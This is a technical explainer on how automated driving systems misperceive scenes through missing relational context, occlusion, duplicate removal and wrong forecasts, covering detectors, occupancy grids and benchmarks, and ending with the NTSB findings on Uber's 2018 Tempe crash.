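# Opaque perception failures in automated driving: missing relational context, occlusion and misread interactions

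## How an automated vehicle represents the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions such as a mapped city area. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. Both depend on a model of the surroundings that software recomputes many times a second from sensor data. The model can be wrong because the system misses an object in plain view. Even when the system detects every object its sensors can reach, the model can be wrong because it lacks a fact about how those objects relate, because one of them hides something else, or because the system wrongly predicts what they will do next. Such errors are hard to catch when the output looks normal and no alarm sounds.

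For example, a bus is stopped at the kerb with its doors open. A child who has just got off is about to cross the road in front of it, and the bus hides the child from an automated car waiting behind. Engineers call the automated car the ego vehicle. The bus and the child are agents, the term for other road users that can move. An experienced human driver would pass the bus slowly in case someone stepped out. The automated car's behaviour depends on what each step of its software passes to the next.

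### From sensors to a planned path

In the classical design, separate modules work in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists them as sensing, localisation on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Each sensor measures something different. Cameras record edges, colour and lighting, which help distinguish a bus from a lorry, but a flat image leaves distance ambiguous. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to give accurate 3D positions as a sparse cloud of points, typically out to 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but its returns are sparser and less precise than lidar's. These figures come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded by cars with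 six cameras, five radars and one lidar. The robotaxi operator Waymo gives a similar account in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and adds that radar works through heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. None of the three sensors can reliably detect a child hidden behind a bus.

Detection turns the sensor data into a list of objects. The detector usually represents each object as a 3D bounding box, a cuboid defined by seven numbers: the position of its centre (x, y, z), its width, length and height, and its yaw, or heading angle. It adds a class label and a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. The nuScenes task also requires a velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. The detector outputs no box for the child. For the bus, it might output a box centred 14 metres ahead and 2 metres to the kerb side, 12 metres long, 2.5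 wide and 3 high, heading straight on, with class "bus" and score 0.97.

Many systems compute an occupancy grid as well, or instead. The software divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates how likely each cell is to be full, and often what fills it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 3D version as an array of size C × X × Y × Z. X, Y and Z are the numbers of cells in each direction, and C is the number of values stored per cell, such as occupancy, motion and class. With 40-centimetre cells, a volume 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000, cells. Some of those cells cover the road in front of the bus. The sensors can't measure these cells directly, so the model fills them in largely from patterns it learned in training. *CoopOcc* (Zhu, Li and colleagues,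 2026) warns that such patterns may be a poor guide to the current scene. If the road in front of most buses in the training data was empty, the model will probably mark these cells as empty too.

A box records an object at one moment. Tracking links boxes from successive moments into a track, the record of one object over time, usually by matching each new box to an existing track's predicted position. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, a track consists of an ID and an object type, plus position, dimensions, heading and velocity ten times a second, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025). Under the nuScenes rules, a detector may use only the last half-second of sensor data, while a tracker may use everything since the scene began. If the child was in view on the pavement two seconds ago and then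 stepped in front of the bus, a tracker could in principle continue the child's track. However, many trackers delete a track after a run of missed detections, and a tracker has no track for a child who was never in view.

Prediction forecasts where each agent will go in the next few seconds. *RetroMotion* (2025) uses typical inputs: one second of past positions, velocities, accelerations and bounding boxes, plus road markings and traffic light states. Its forecasts cover up to eight seconds. A standard test on the same Waymo data, described in *MotionLM* (2023), requires six possible paths per agent, each with a likelihood. A harder version requires six joint futures for two interacting agents, with each future giving a path for both. For the bus, the forecast might put 0.7 on staying at the kerb and 0.2 on pulling out. The child has no track, so it gets no forecast. Prediction in a real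 car also has worse inputs than this benchmark provides. The benchmark's tracks come from an offboard labelling system with much higher fidelity than typical onboard perception, according to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

The planner uses the tracks, forecasts and map to choose the ego vehicle's path and speed. A controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking. If the planner's inputs show a stationary bus, a clear oncoming lane and no pedestrian, pulling out and passing the bus at normal speed is a reasonable plan.

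### Scoring a detector

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with reference boxes drawn by people or offline software. One measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. An IoU of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means no overlap. *CenterNet3D* (2020) reports that KITTI, an older benchmark, requires an IoU of 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that correspond to a real object. Accepting detections with lower confidence scores raises recall and tends to lower precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the minimum accepted confidence score changes.

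IoU penalises the same position error more heavily for small objects. If a box is off by 60 centimetres along its length, the IoU is about 0.76 for a car 4.5 metres long but zero for a pedestrian 60 centimetres deep. Caesar and colleagues therefore count a match when the centres of the two boxes are close enough on the ground, and they average the results over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that this separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent. The benchmark measures errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes separately.

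A detector can score well on all of this without detecting the child. The nuScenes annotators drew a box only where at least one lidar or radar point fell on the object. A child completely hidden by the bus therefore has no reference box, and a detector is not penalized for outputting nothing there. The scores are also averages over many objects, most of which have no bearing on what the car should do next. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) concluded that testing perception for safety remained an open problem.

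### Causes of error at the bus stop

Hoss and colleagues sort errors in an object list by their form, as errors of state (the list gives too low a speed), existence (a road user is missing from it) or class (a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist). These categories don't explain why the list differs from the street, and errors at the bus stop can have several quite different causes.

An automated vehicle's representation of the road can lack relational context, meaning facts about how objects relate to one another or to the road, such as "towed by", "getting off" or "giving way to". Suppose its object list holds a bus and three pedestrians on the pavement, all with accurate boxes. If the list doesn't record that the pedestrians have just got off the bus, the bus is equivalent to a parked lorry, and the main reason to expect a child in the road is missing even though every measurement is right.

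Occlusion occurs when one object partly or wholly blocks a sensor's view of another. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the occluded area H as the part of the map outside both O, the space that objects occupy, and V, the space visible to the ego vehicle. In symbols, H = Ō ∩ V̄, where the bar means "everything outside". The strip of road in front of the bus belongs to H, so the child there leaves no trace in the sensor data even when the sensors work perfectly. Moving the vehicle a metre sideways might bring the child into view.

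Suppose the child now steps out from behind the bus while a low sun shines straight into the front camera. The detector again misses the child, although nothing blocks the view. This is partial sensor failure, in which glare, dirt, a dead camera or missing lidar beams degrade or remove some of the data while the system keeps running. In *M²-Occ* (2026), which examines occupancy models with missing camera views, the baseline model failed to detect the road and the vehicles ahead when it lost its front camera.

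Finally, the forecast can be wrong even when the sensors, detector and tracker all work correctly. The child stands in full view at the corner of the bus, and the track shows a speed of zero. The software predicts that the child will most likely stay there, but the child runs. Engineers call this a misread intention, although the software has no representation of what the child wants, only about a second of past motion, a map and a set of likelihoods.

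In practice, these causes overlap. Having just got off a bus is good evidence that someone may cross the road, so a vehicle that misses this relation can misread the person's intention. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) attributes incomplete perception to a somewhat different set of causes, namely occlusion, unknown objects and sensor failure. Unknown objects, which are kinds of object that the training data did not cover, are a separate problem, but a vehicle can miss a relation or misread an intention even when every object is familiar and in plain view.

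Whether a misread intention counts as a perception failure depends partly on how "perception" is defined. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the word narrowly, for finding and measuring objects, and treat prediction as the next module. In the broad sense, perception means understanding the scene, and Zhu and colleagues describe turning sensor observations into "structured scene understanding". The discussion below uses the broad sense, which includes prediction, and names the step where each failure arose, because an engineer told only of a "perception failure" would not know whether to examine a lens, a detector or a forecast.

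### Failures with and without an alarm

An opaque failure is a wrong reading of the scene that the system does not flag and that its output does not reveal. If dirt blocks the front camera and the software responds by asking the driver to take over or stopping a driverless car, the failure is not opaque. If the same dirt merely removes a child from the object list, the list looks exactly like one for an empty road. Occlusion is not opaque when the system marks the hidden strip in front of a bus as unobserved and slows down for it. Without that mark, the output is the same whether the system found the strip empty or could not see it.

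Research on drivers uses the closely related term "silent failure". According to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), most design work has gone into takeover requests, the alerts that prompt a driver to resume control, but silent failures may be at least as dangerous and can start in perception, decision-making or control. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that in 31 of 100 challenging scenarios, the system gave no internal sign that its perception had degraded.

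Alarms can also fail. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) because its degradation detection failed to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. For a supervising driver, the absence of a warning is itself a cue that the system is working. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), on lane keeping in production cars, notes that drivers rely heavily on the displayed detection status, and that research had not established whether this display accurately reflects the system's perception. In a car without a driver, there is no one behind the wheel who might notice the child before the system does.

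### Modular and end-to-end designs

The chain from detection to planning is called the modular design. Engineers can debug or replace one part at a time, but errors pass from one stage to the next. Hu and colleagues describe perception noise that later stages amplify. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a planner may also work from simplified descriptions that discard information in the original sensor data.

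An end-to-end model learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a planned path or controls, and training adjusts all its parts together to improve the final driving result. Tesla switched to this design with version 12 of FSD in 2024, when a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy.

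Guan and colleagues observe that many current end-to-end systems still keep occupancy fields or object queries (learned slots that can each stand for one object). Hu and colleagues distinguish action-only models, which go straight from sensor data to actions, from perception-action models, which are also trained on tasks such as mapping and tracking. Of the end-to-end models without a language component that they date to 2025, three are action-only and ten are perception-action. Waymo's commercial system is also a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs objects, semantic attributes and road layout elements, partly so that the company can check correctness and safety while the car drives. A separate layer then verifies each proposed path.

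The content of an object's entry has changed more. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that programmers of early systems chose the fields by hand, such as vehicle type, speed and whether the turn signal was on. Waymo's model instead learns how best to represent each object. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter that no one can list all the variables needed to drive well. A learned representation might therefore include something like "has just got off the bus" without anyone having defined a field for it, but nobody can check this simply by reading the representation.

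Companies disagree about how much of this structure to keep. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that single end-to-end systems introduce risks because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo is defending its own design, and Tesla and the British developer Wayve expect simpler architectures to win as they scale up. End-to-end training does not by itself ensure that a system keeps track of a hidden road user. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner built around learned object queries, dropped a road user as soon as another vehicle hid it completely, then planned a path that crossed the one the road user went on to take.

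## What boxes and occupancy grids leave out

A planner can act only on the information it receives. Boxes and occupancy grids both omit some facts about the street by design, including some that affect what the vehicle should do.

### The many-to-one argument

The theoretical case against a plain list of boxes has three premises:

1. Many different scenes produce the same list of boxes.
2. Some scenes that share a list call for different actions.
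3. The planner reads only the list, so it chooses the same action whenever the list is the same.

The planner therefore acts wrongly in at least one of those scenes. Let f(s) be the list that perception outputs for scene s, and let g be the planner's rule for turning a list into an action. If f(s₁) = f(s₂), then g(f(s₁)) = g(f(s₂)) for any rule g, so a better planner doesn't help when no single action suits both scenes. A more accurate detector doesn't help either, because the list was already accurate both times.

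In a hypothetical example, a car stands at the kerb with a small trailer 80 centimetres behind it. In one scene, the car is empty and the trailer belongs to a neighbour. In another, a drawbar joins the two and the driver is about to pull out. Both scenes produce a 4.5-metre car box and a 3-metre trailer box, in the same positions and with zero speed. An ego vehicle approaching from behind can pass the unhitched pair at normal speed, but it should hold back from the hitched pair because 8.3 metres of car and trailer are about to pull into its lane.

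The conclusion depends on the second premise. Holding back would be safe in both scenes, so a cautious planner can avoid the collision, but it will hesitate behind every parked trailer. Suppose that passing carries no penalty if the trailer is parked and a penalty of 100 if the pair pulls out, while waiting carries a penalty of 1 if the trailer is parked and none otherwise. If a fraction p of such lists come from pairs about to leave, the average penalty is 100p for passing and 1 − p for waiting. Passing has the lower average penalty whenever p is below 1/101, or about 1%. Below that rate, a planner tuned to minimize the average penalty always passes, so it makes the wrong choice whenever the pair is about to leave.

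The argument proves only that such errors are possible. Every description of a street leaves something out, and most of the missing facts, such as the colour of the trailer, don't affect how to drive. Finding out how often they do matter requires evidence from the road, which includes a real case of a pickup being towed.

### Training and scoring one object at a time

The usual way of building detectors does little to supply the missing relation. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KLDrive*, write each detection as a triple (b, c, s) of object state, class and confidence score, which has no place for a fact about two objects. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, typically has the same shape:

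L = Σᵢ [L_class(i) + L_box(i)]

For each object, the loss includes one penalty for a wrong class and another for a misplaced box. If both boxes are right in the trailer example, the loss is the same whether or not the network responds to the drawbar. The network may still learn to respond to drawbars if they help it recognise trailers, but the loss doesn't reward it for identifying which car a trailer is attached to.

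Scoring also leaves out relations. Average precision is calculated separately for each class, and Upganlawar (2026) took advantage of this in a contest entry described in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*. The detector, which used roadside lidar data, found trucks but tended to label them as ordinary vehicles, so Upganlawar let one detection count under both classes, with the truck version ranked low. Extra detections at the bottom of a ranking cannot reduce the precision already achieved above them. The final entry contained 17,575 predictions for 1,547 real objects, about 11 for each. This broke no rule, and Upganlawar disclosed it. But listing one object as both a truck and some other vehicle describes a junction poorly, and doing so did not lower the score.

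Questions about a scene test more of what a driver needs. Tian and colleagues combined the output of three detectors into a graph of scene facts, then had a language model use it to answer questions about existence, number, motion and relative position. The model answered 65.04% correctly on the NuScenes-QA benchmark, and 84.49% when the object facts were fully correct. Faulty object facts account for about 19 percentage points of the shortfall, and another 15 or so remain without them. The relations tested are also easier than ones such as "hitched to", which software cannot calculate from two box positions as it can "behind".

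### How duplicate removal deletes people

A box list can also lose a person the detector found. Detectors often propose many boxes for each object, since several slightly shifted boxes fit it well. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes. In the textbook's face-detection example, NMS reduces 60 raw detections to 2, one for each face.

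Suppose a camera image shows two pedestrians, each in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, with one box 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate. If the offset is 16 pixels instead, the boxes share 2,400 square pixels out of 5,600. Their IoU is then 0.43, and NMS keeps both. For an offset of d pixels, the IoU is (40 − d)/(40 + d), so NMS deletes one pedestrian's box whenever the offset is below about 13 pixels.

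When non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes one of two pedestrians standing close together, the failure is opaque because the final list holds one well-placed pedestrian with a high score and no sign of the second. The deleted person is likely to be the one standing behind, since a partly hidden body tends to score lower. People often stand this close together because of a relation that matters, as when a parent holds a child's hand or one passenger follows another off a bus.

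No fixed overlap threshold avoids both missed people and false detections. On footage of pedestrian crowds, *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) found that raising the threshold kept more real people but also let through more high-scoring false detections. *NMS by Representative Region* (2020) proposed comparing only the visible parts of people, which overlap less than their full bodies.

Comparing boxes from above also helps, because people at different distances from the camera no longer overlap. Upganlawar's pedestrian boxes were about 70 centimetres wide. Two square boxes of that size, side by side, exceed an IoU of 0.3 only if their centres are within about 38 centimetres of each other. Even so, Upganlawar reports that raising the pedestrian threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lifted mean average precision over three classes from 0.0751 to 0.4295. Something else must have changed too, because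 the mean rose by 0.35 and a change to one class in three can raise it by at most 0.33. In a later, more informative test on the same track, moving the pedestrian threshold back to 0.3 removed 2,039 of 11,522 predictions, including real pedestrians. Pedestrian average precision fell by only 0.0032, from about 0.19, so a developer watching only the score would hardly have noticed the loss.

Many newer detectors don't use NMS. Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction and penalises the others, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. In *MDS-DETR* (2026), adding NMS to such a detector slightly worsened its results. Detectors of this type at first had trouble with crowds, according to *CrowdQuery* (2025), but the NMS threshold now matters much less. When *Order Matters* (2026) applied NMS to several of them on CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded images, a threshold of 0.7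 lowered average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while 0.8 or 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2. The network must still determine whether two similar candidates are one person or two, and a wrong merger leaves as little trace as a deleted box.

### Free, occupied and unknown cells

An occupancy grid records only which cells are full, so it doesn't need to determine how many objects there are. This suits things that boxes fit badly. A box around a lorry with an outstretched crane arm either cuts off the arm or includes a lot of empty air, whereas a grid can fill just the cells the arm occupies. A fallen tree can fill cells even if the detector has no class for trees. Zhu and colleagues list drivable surfaces, static structures, free space and irregular regions among the things boxes don't model. A grid can also mark a place as unobserved, which a plain box list cannot.

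Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, describe how a classical grid tells empty cells from unobserved ones. For each cell, the software stores the log-odds of the probability P that the cell is full:

L = ln(P / (1 − P))

A cell starts at P = 0.5, which gives L = 0, and each new reading adds to or subtracts from L. In the paper's experiments, a laser beam that passes through a cell subtracts 0.4, and a beam that ends in it (a hit) adds 0.85. After five beams have passed through, L = −2 and P = 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The software keeps L between −2 and 3.5 so that the map can change quickly when the world does. If a pedestrian then steps into the cell, three hits bring L to 0.55 and P to 0.63. Without the lower limit, 50 "free" readings would have taken L to −20, and it would take 24 hits to outweigh them. At ten scans a second, that would take 2.4 seconds instead of 0.3.

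A cell in front of the stopped bus gets no readings, because every beam towards it ends at the bus. Its probability of being occupied stays at 0.5, but a cell with 8 hits and 17 "free" readings also ends up at 0.5. OctoMap distinguishes the two cases by creating no entry for a cell that no beam has reached. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Grigorescu and Zaha, 2025) uses a related method, Dempster-Shafer theory, which can store belief in "free", "occupied" and "could be either" separately. The test car combined lidar and radar in a grid 125 metres square with 25-centimetre cells. Its software also let the evidence in a cell fade when no new data arrived, which is sensible for a moving car but means that a child who walks behind the bus gradually fades from the grid.

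The planner must then decide how to treat unknown cells. Hornung and colleagues note that navigation software often applies a threshold, counting a cell as occupied if its probability reaches the threshold and as free otherwise. A hidden cell with a probability of exactly 0.5 therefore counts as occupied at a threshold of 0.5 but as free at 0.51. They advise planning paths only through cells that the sensors have measured as free.

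That rule suits a slow robot in a corridor better than a car in traffic, where almost every parked vehicle hides some space from which someone might emerge. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that always planning for the highest possible risk can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the vehicle dangerously unpredictable to others. According to *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), methods that calculate everywhere a hidden agent could go often overestimate the risk, while learned forecasts have difficulty predicting what a blind zone contains. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) combines the two approaches in a planner that aims for the likely outcome but keeps a fallback ready for a much wider set of possibilities. All these methods need a grid or map that still marks the hidden space as hidden. Experiments discussed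 below measure the practical effects of occlusion.

### Learned occupancy and unobserved cells

Learned 3D occupancy models often drop the "unknown" label. The standard set-up in *CGOcc* (2026), a camera-based model, has 17 classes for occupied cells, one for free space and none for "unknown", so the model has to label every hidden cell as either free or one of the occupied classes. Close scores between classes would hint at doubt, but the label does not show them.

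Training labels do distinguish free space from unobserved space. *InfraOcc* (2026), a benchmark for roadside sensors, describes the usual procedure. Software gathers lidar points into a grid and traces rays outward from the sensor. Cells with points in them are occupied, cells that a ray crosses before the first surface are free, and cells behind that surface are unobserved. Training then ignores the unobserved cells. In *ShelfOcc* (2025), for instance, a visibility mask limits the training penalty to errors in places the cameras could have seen. *CGOcc* likewise computes its scores only on camera-visible cells. The strip of road in front of the bus therefore counts in neither training nor testing, but the trained model still labels it on every run.

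Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction*, found that models trained with a visibility mask tended to fill the space behind a surface with copies of that surface, because training did not penalize this. In the bus example, the model might extend the bus several metres forward over the hidden strip. This error could also raise a model's score. If the real wall is one cell thick, a thick predicted wall that starts one cell too near scores an IoU of 0.5, because one of the two visible cells it fills is correct. If the predicted wall starts one cell too far away, it scores zero. Liu and colleagues estimate that this effect inflated benchmark results by 5 to 15 points. They proposed a different metric, RayIoU, which sends simulated rays into the predicted grid and checks only the distance and class of the first full cell that each ray meets. The rays can also start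 from places the car passed earlier or later, so the test covers some cells that are hidden at the current moment.

Leaving out the mask causes a different problem. Liu and colleagues found that the labels mark some areas as free only because the lidar never scanned them, so a model trained on all cells learns to predict that such areas are empty. Whether the model labels the hidden strip as bus or as open road, its prediction does not depend on whether a child is standing there.

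The labels are incomplete even for vehicles in plain view, since lidar reaches only the sides that face it. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PanoBench*, measured this in a simulated town where they knew the full shape of every object. They rebuilt the labels in the style of Occ3D, a widely used benchmark, and compared them with the true shapes. The overlap (IoU) was 5.9% for vehicles and 11.4% for pedestrians. Their own method, which fits a complete 3D model to each object, reached 59.1% and 46.0%. If any part of an object was in view during a short window of recent frames, PanoBench scores the whole object, even if something now hides it. A model would therefore lose points for dropping a child who has just walked behind the bus, but not for missing a child who was never in view. *Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) also introduces masks that allow scoring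 in occluded regions, so the practice of ignoring hidden cells is beginning to change.

A planner could treat filled-in cells more cautiously than measured ones if the system distinguished between them. *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for space robots. Its filter keeps a model's predictions about places the robot has barely seen, and drops any prediction that repeated observation has failed to support.

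### Cells without identity or links

Even a correct grid would not resolve the trailer example. Semantic occupancy, the usual kind, records the class of each occupied cell but not which object it belongs to, so two cars parked bumper to bumper may appear as a single block of "car" cells. Feng and colleagues point out that a test of semantic occupancy cannot show whether a model separates adjacent vehicles.

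The drawbar is perhaps 10 centimetres thick, too thin for the usual 40-centimetre cells to resolve. Finer cells could resolve it in principle, but camera models cannot yet predict their contents reliably. When Feng and colleagues reduced the cell size from 40 to 10 centimetres, the IoU of both models they tested fell from about 74% to 38.5%. The images were no sharper than before, so a small error in estimated depth now put a surface several cells out of place.

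Panoptic occupancy records which cells belong to which object, which plain occupancy grids leave out, by giving all of an object's cells the same number. Models do this much less accurately on real streets than in simulation. Feng and colleagues report that SparseOcc, Liu and colleagues' model, scored 60.1 in simulation on a ray-based measure of whether surfaces and classes are right, and 44.1 on a related measure that also requires correct grouping into objects. On real nuScenes scenes, it scored 46.5 and 20.1. Feng and colleagues conclude that grouping, more than classification, is the main bottleneck in real scenes.

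Grouping cells into objects, even perfectly, doesn't show how those objects are related. PanoBench stores each occupied cell's label as p = βc + i, where c is the class, i is the object's number and β is a constant large enough to keep the two apart. This label distinguishes trailer 7 from car 3, but the format cannot record that the trailer is hitched to the car.

### When other information fills the gap

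The main objection to the many-to-one argument is that almost no real planner works from a single list of boxes. Planners also use motion history, attributes and, increasingly, learned features, any of which could distinguish the two trailers. This objection often refutes the third premise, that the planner uses only the list.

Motion history can reveal a relation once it has affected how things move. After the car and trailer have travelled a few metres with the same gap between them, a tracker has good evidence that they are joined. Grigorescu and Zaha similarly feed their network a sequence of grids so that it can learn how the scene is changing. But in the original example both vehicles are standing still, and ten seconds of history would show no movement. The evidence appears when the trailer starts to swing out, which may be too late for an ego vehicle already alongside. History can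 also restore a missing object, though not always in time. Tian and colleagues fill gaps in a track by interpolating between an earlier and a later sighting. This works well for the offline analysis they designed it for, but a car on the road does not yet have the later sighting.

Attributes work for relations that someone thought of in advance. If the list has a field for "hitched to" and the detector fills it in correctly, the two scenes no longer produce identical lists. A scene graph extends this to many kinds of relation. *GraphPilot* (2025) builds one for each moment, with nodes for road users, lanes, junctions, traffic lights and signs, and labelled links between them. Scale is a difficulty because forty objects form 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs, each of which might stand in several relations. *GraphPilot* therefore restricts which kinds of node can be linked. The graph still omits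 any relation outside the chosen vocabulary, and the software that detects relations can make mistakes.

The strongest reply to this argument is that the features an end-to-end model computes from images may preserve traces of the drawbar, the lit brake lights and the driver at the wheel. If these features differ between the two scenes, the argument no longer applies. A correct decision is then possible but not guaranteed, because training has to include enough departing trailers for the model to learn that the difference matters, and with p below 1% there may be few. Whether current models represent such relations is an empirical question, discussed below with the experiments on context and interaction.

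None of this helps when the two scenes produce the same sensor data, as an empty road and one with a fully hidden child may. Here f(s) is the raw sensor data itself, and no feature computed from it can separate the two cases. The vehicle's only options are to move to get a better view, receive data from another source, or drive as though a child might be there.

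## Crash and recall reports: road users detected but misread

Four episodes in the United States between 2018 and 2026 provide evidence from real roads, which the trailer example could not. In each, the sensors detected the other road user, but the vehicle then acted on an incorrect estimate of what that road user was doing or would do next.

The documents behind these episodes differ in weight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes and determines their probable cause without assigning legal blame. It has published a final report on only one of the four, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. For the others, the main document is a safety recall report, in which a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a defect and describes the remedy. (A safety recall has nothing to do with a detector's recall.)

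### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across an avenue in Tempe. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk. An Uber test operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the vehicle's logs to trace how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

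| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
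| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the same investigation, describes how Uber's software made these forecasts. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. Vehicles in a traffic lane were normally assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" were assigned no goal, so the software treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

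Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. That left it with one position, and calculating a speed takes at least two (v = (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁)). After each change, the software treated the woman as a new object with no known motion. This is a real instance of the many-to-one problem, because at that moment the forecasting step received the same information for a person walking into the road as it would have received for an object standing at the same spot, even though the sensors had recorded the difference.

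Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough to correct the forecast. When a classification lasted for more than a moment, the software predicted movement in the wrong direction because of the goal it attached to that class. At 3.9 seconds before impact it predicted that a "vehicle" would travel along the lane to the SUV's left, and at 2.5 seconds it predicted the same for a "bicycle". The woman was walking across that lane towards the SUV's path.

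Classifying the person as a pedestrian would have helped, but only to a limited extent. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their measured motion, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this crash. In its account of the logs, the NTSB attributes this failure to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not allow for jaywalking, but in its analysis it says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system (ADS). The published logs don't show whether the fault was a rule that tied the pedestrian class to certain places or an ordinary recognition error.

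The wrong forecasts left too little time to stop. When the software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph and, based on the logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking alone took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. Within those limits, stopping from 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres. The SUV was 42 metres away about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting a bicycle in the next lane.

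Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Its rules did not allow it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

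The failure was therefore opaque to the operator almost to the end. The ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, and for 5.4 seconds after the first detection it did not alert the operator that it could not reliably identify something in the road.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

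The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing causes the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. The company could review operators' behaviour on video but rarely did.

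Uber expected its vehicles to encounter jaywalkers, but its software had no provision for them. The vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians.

The Volvo's emergency braking might have made up for some of this, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a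 moving dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

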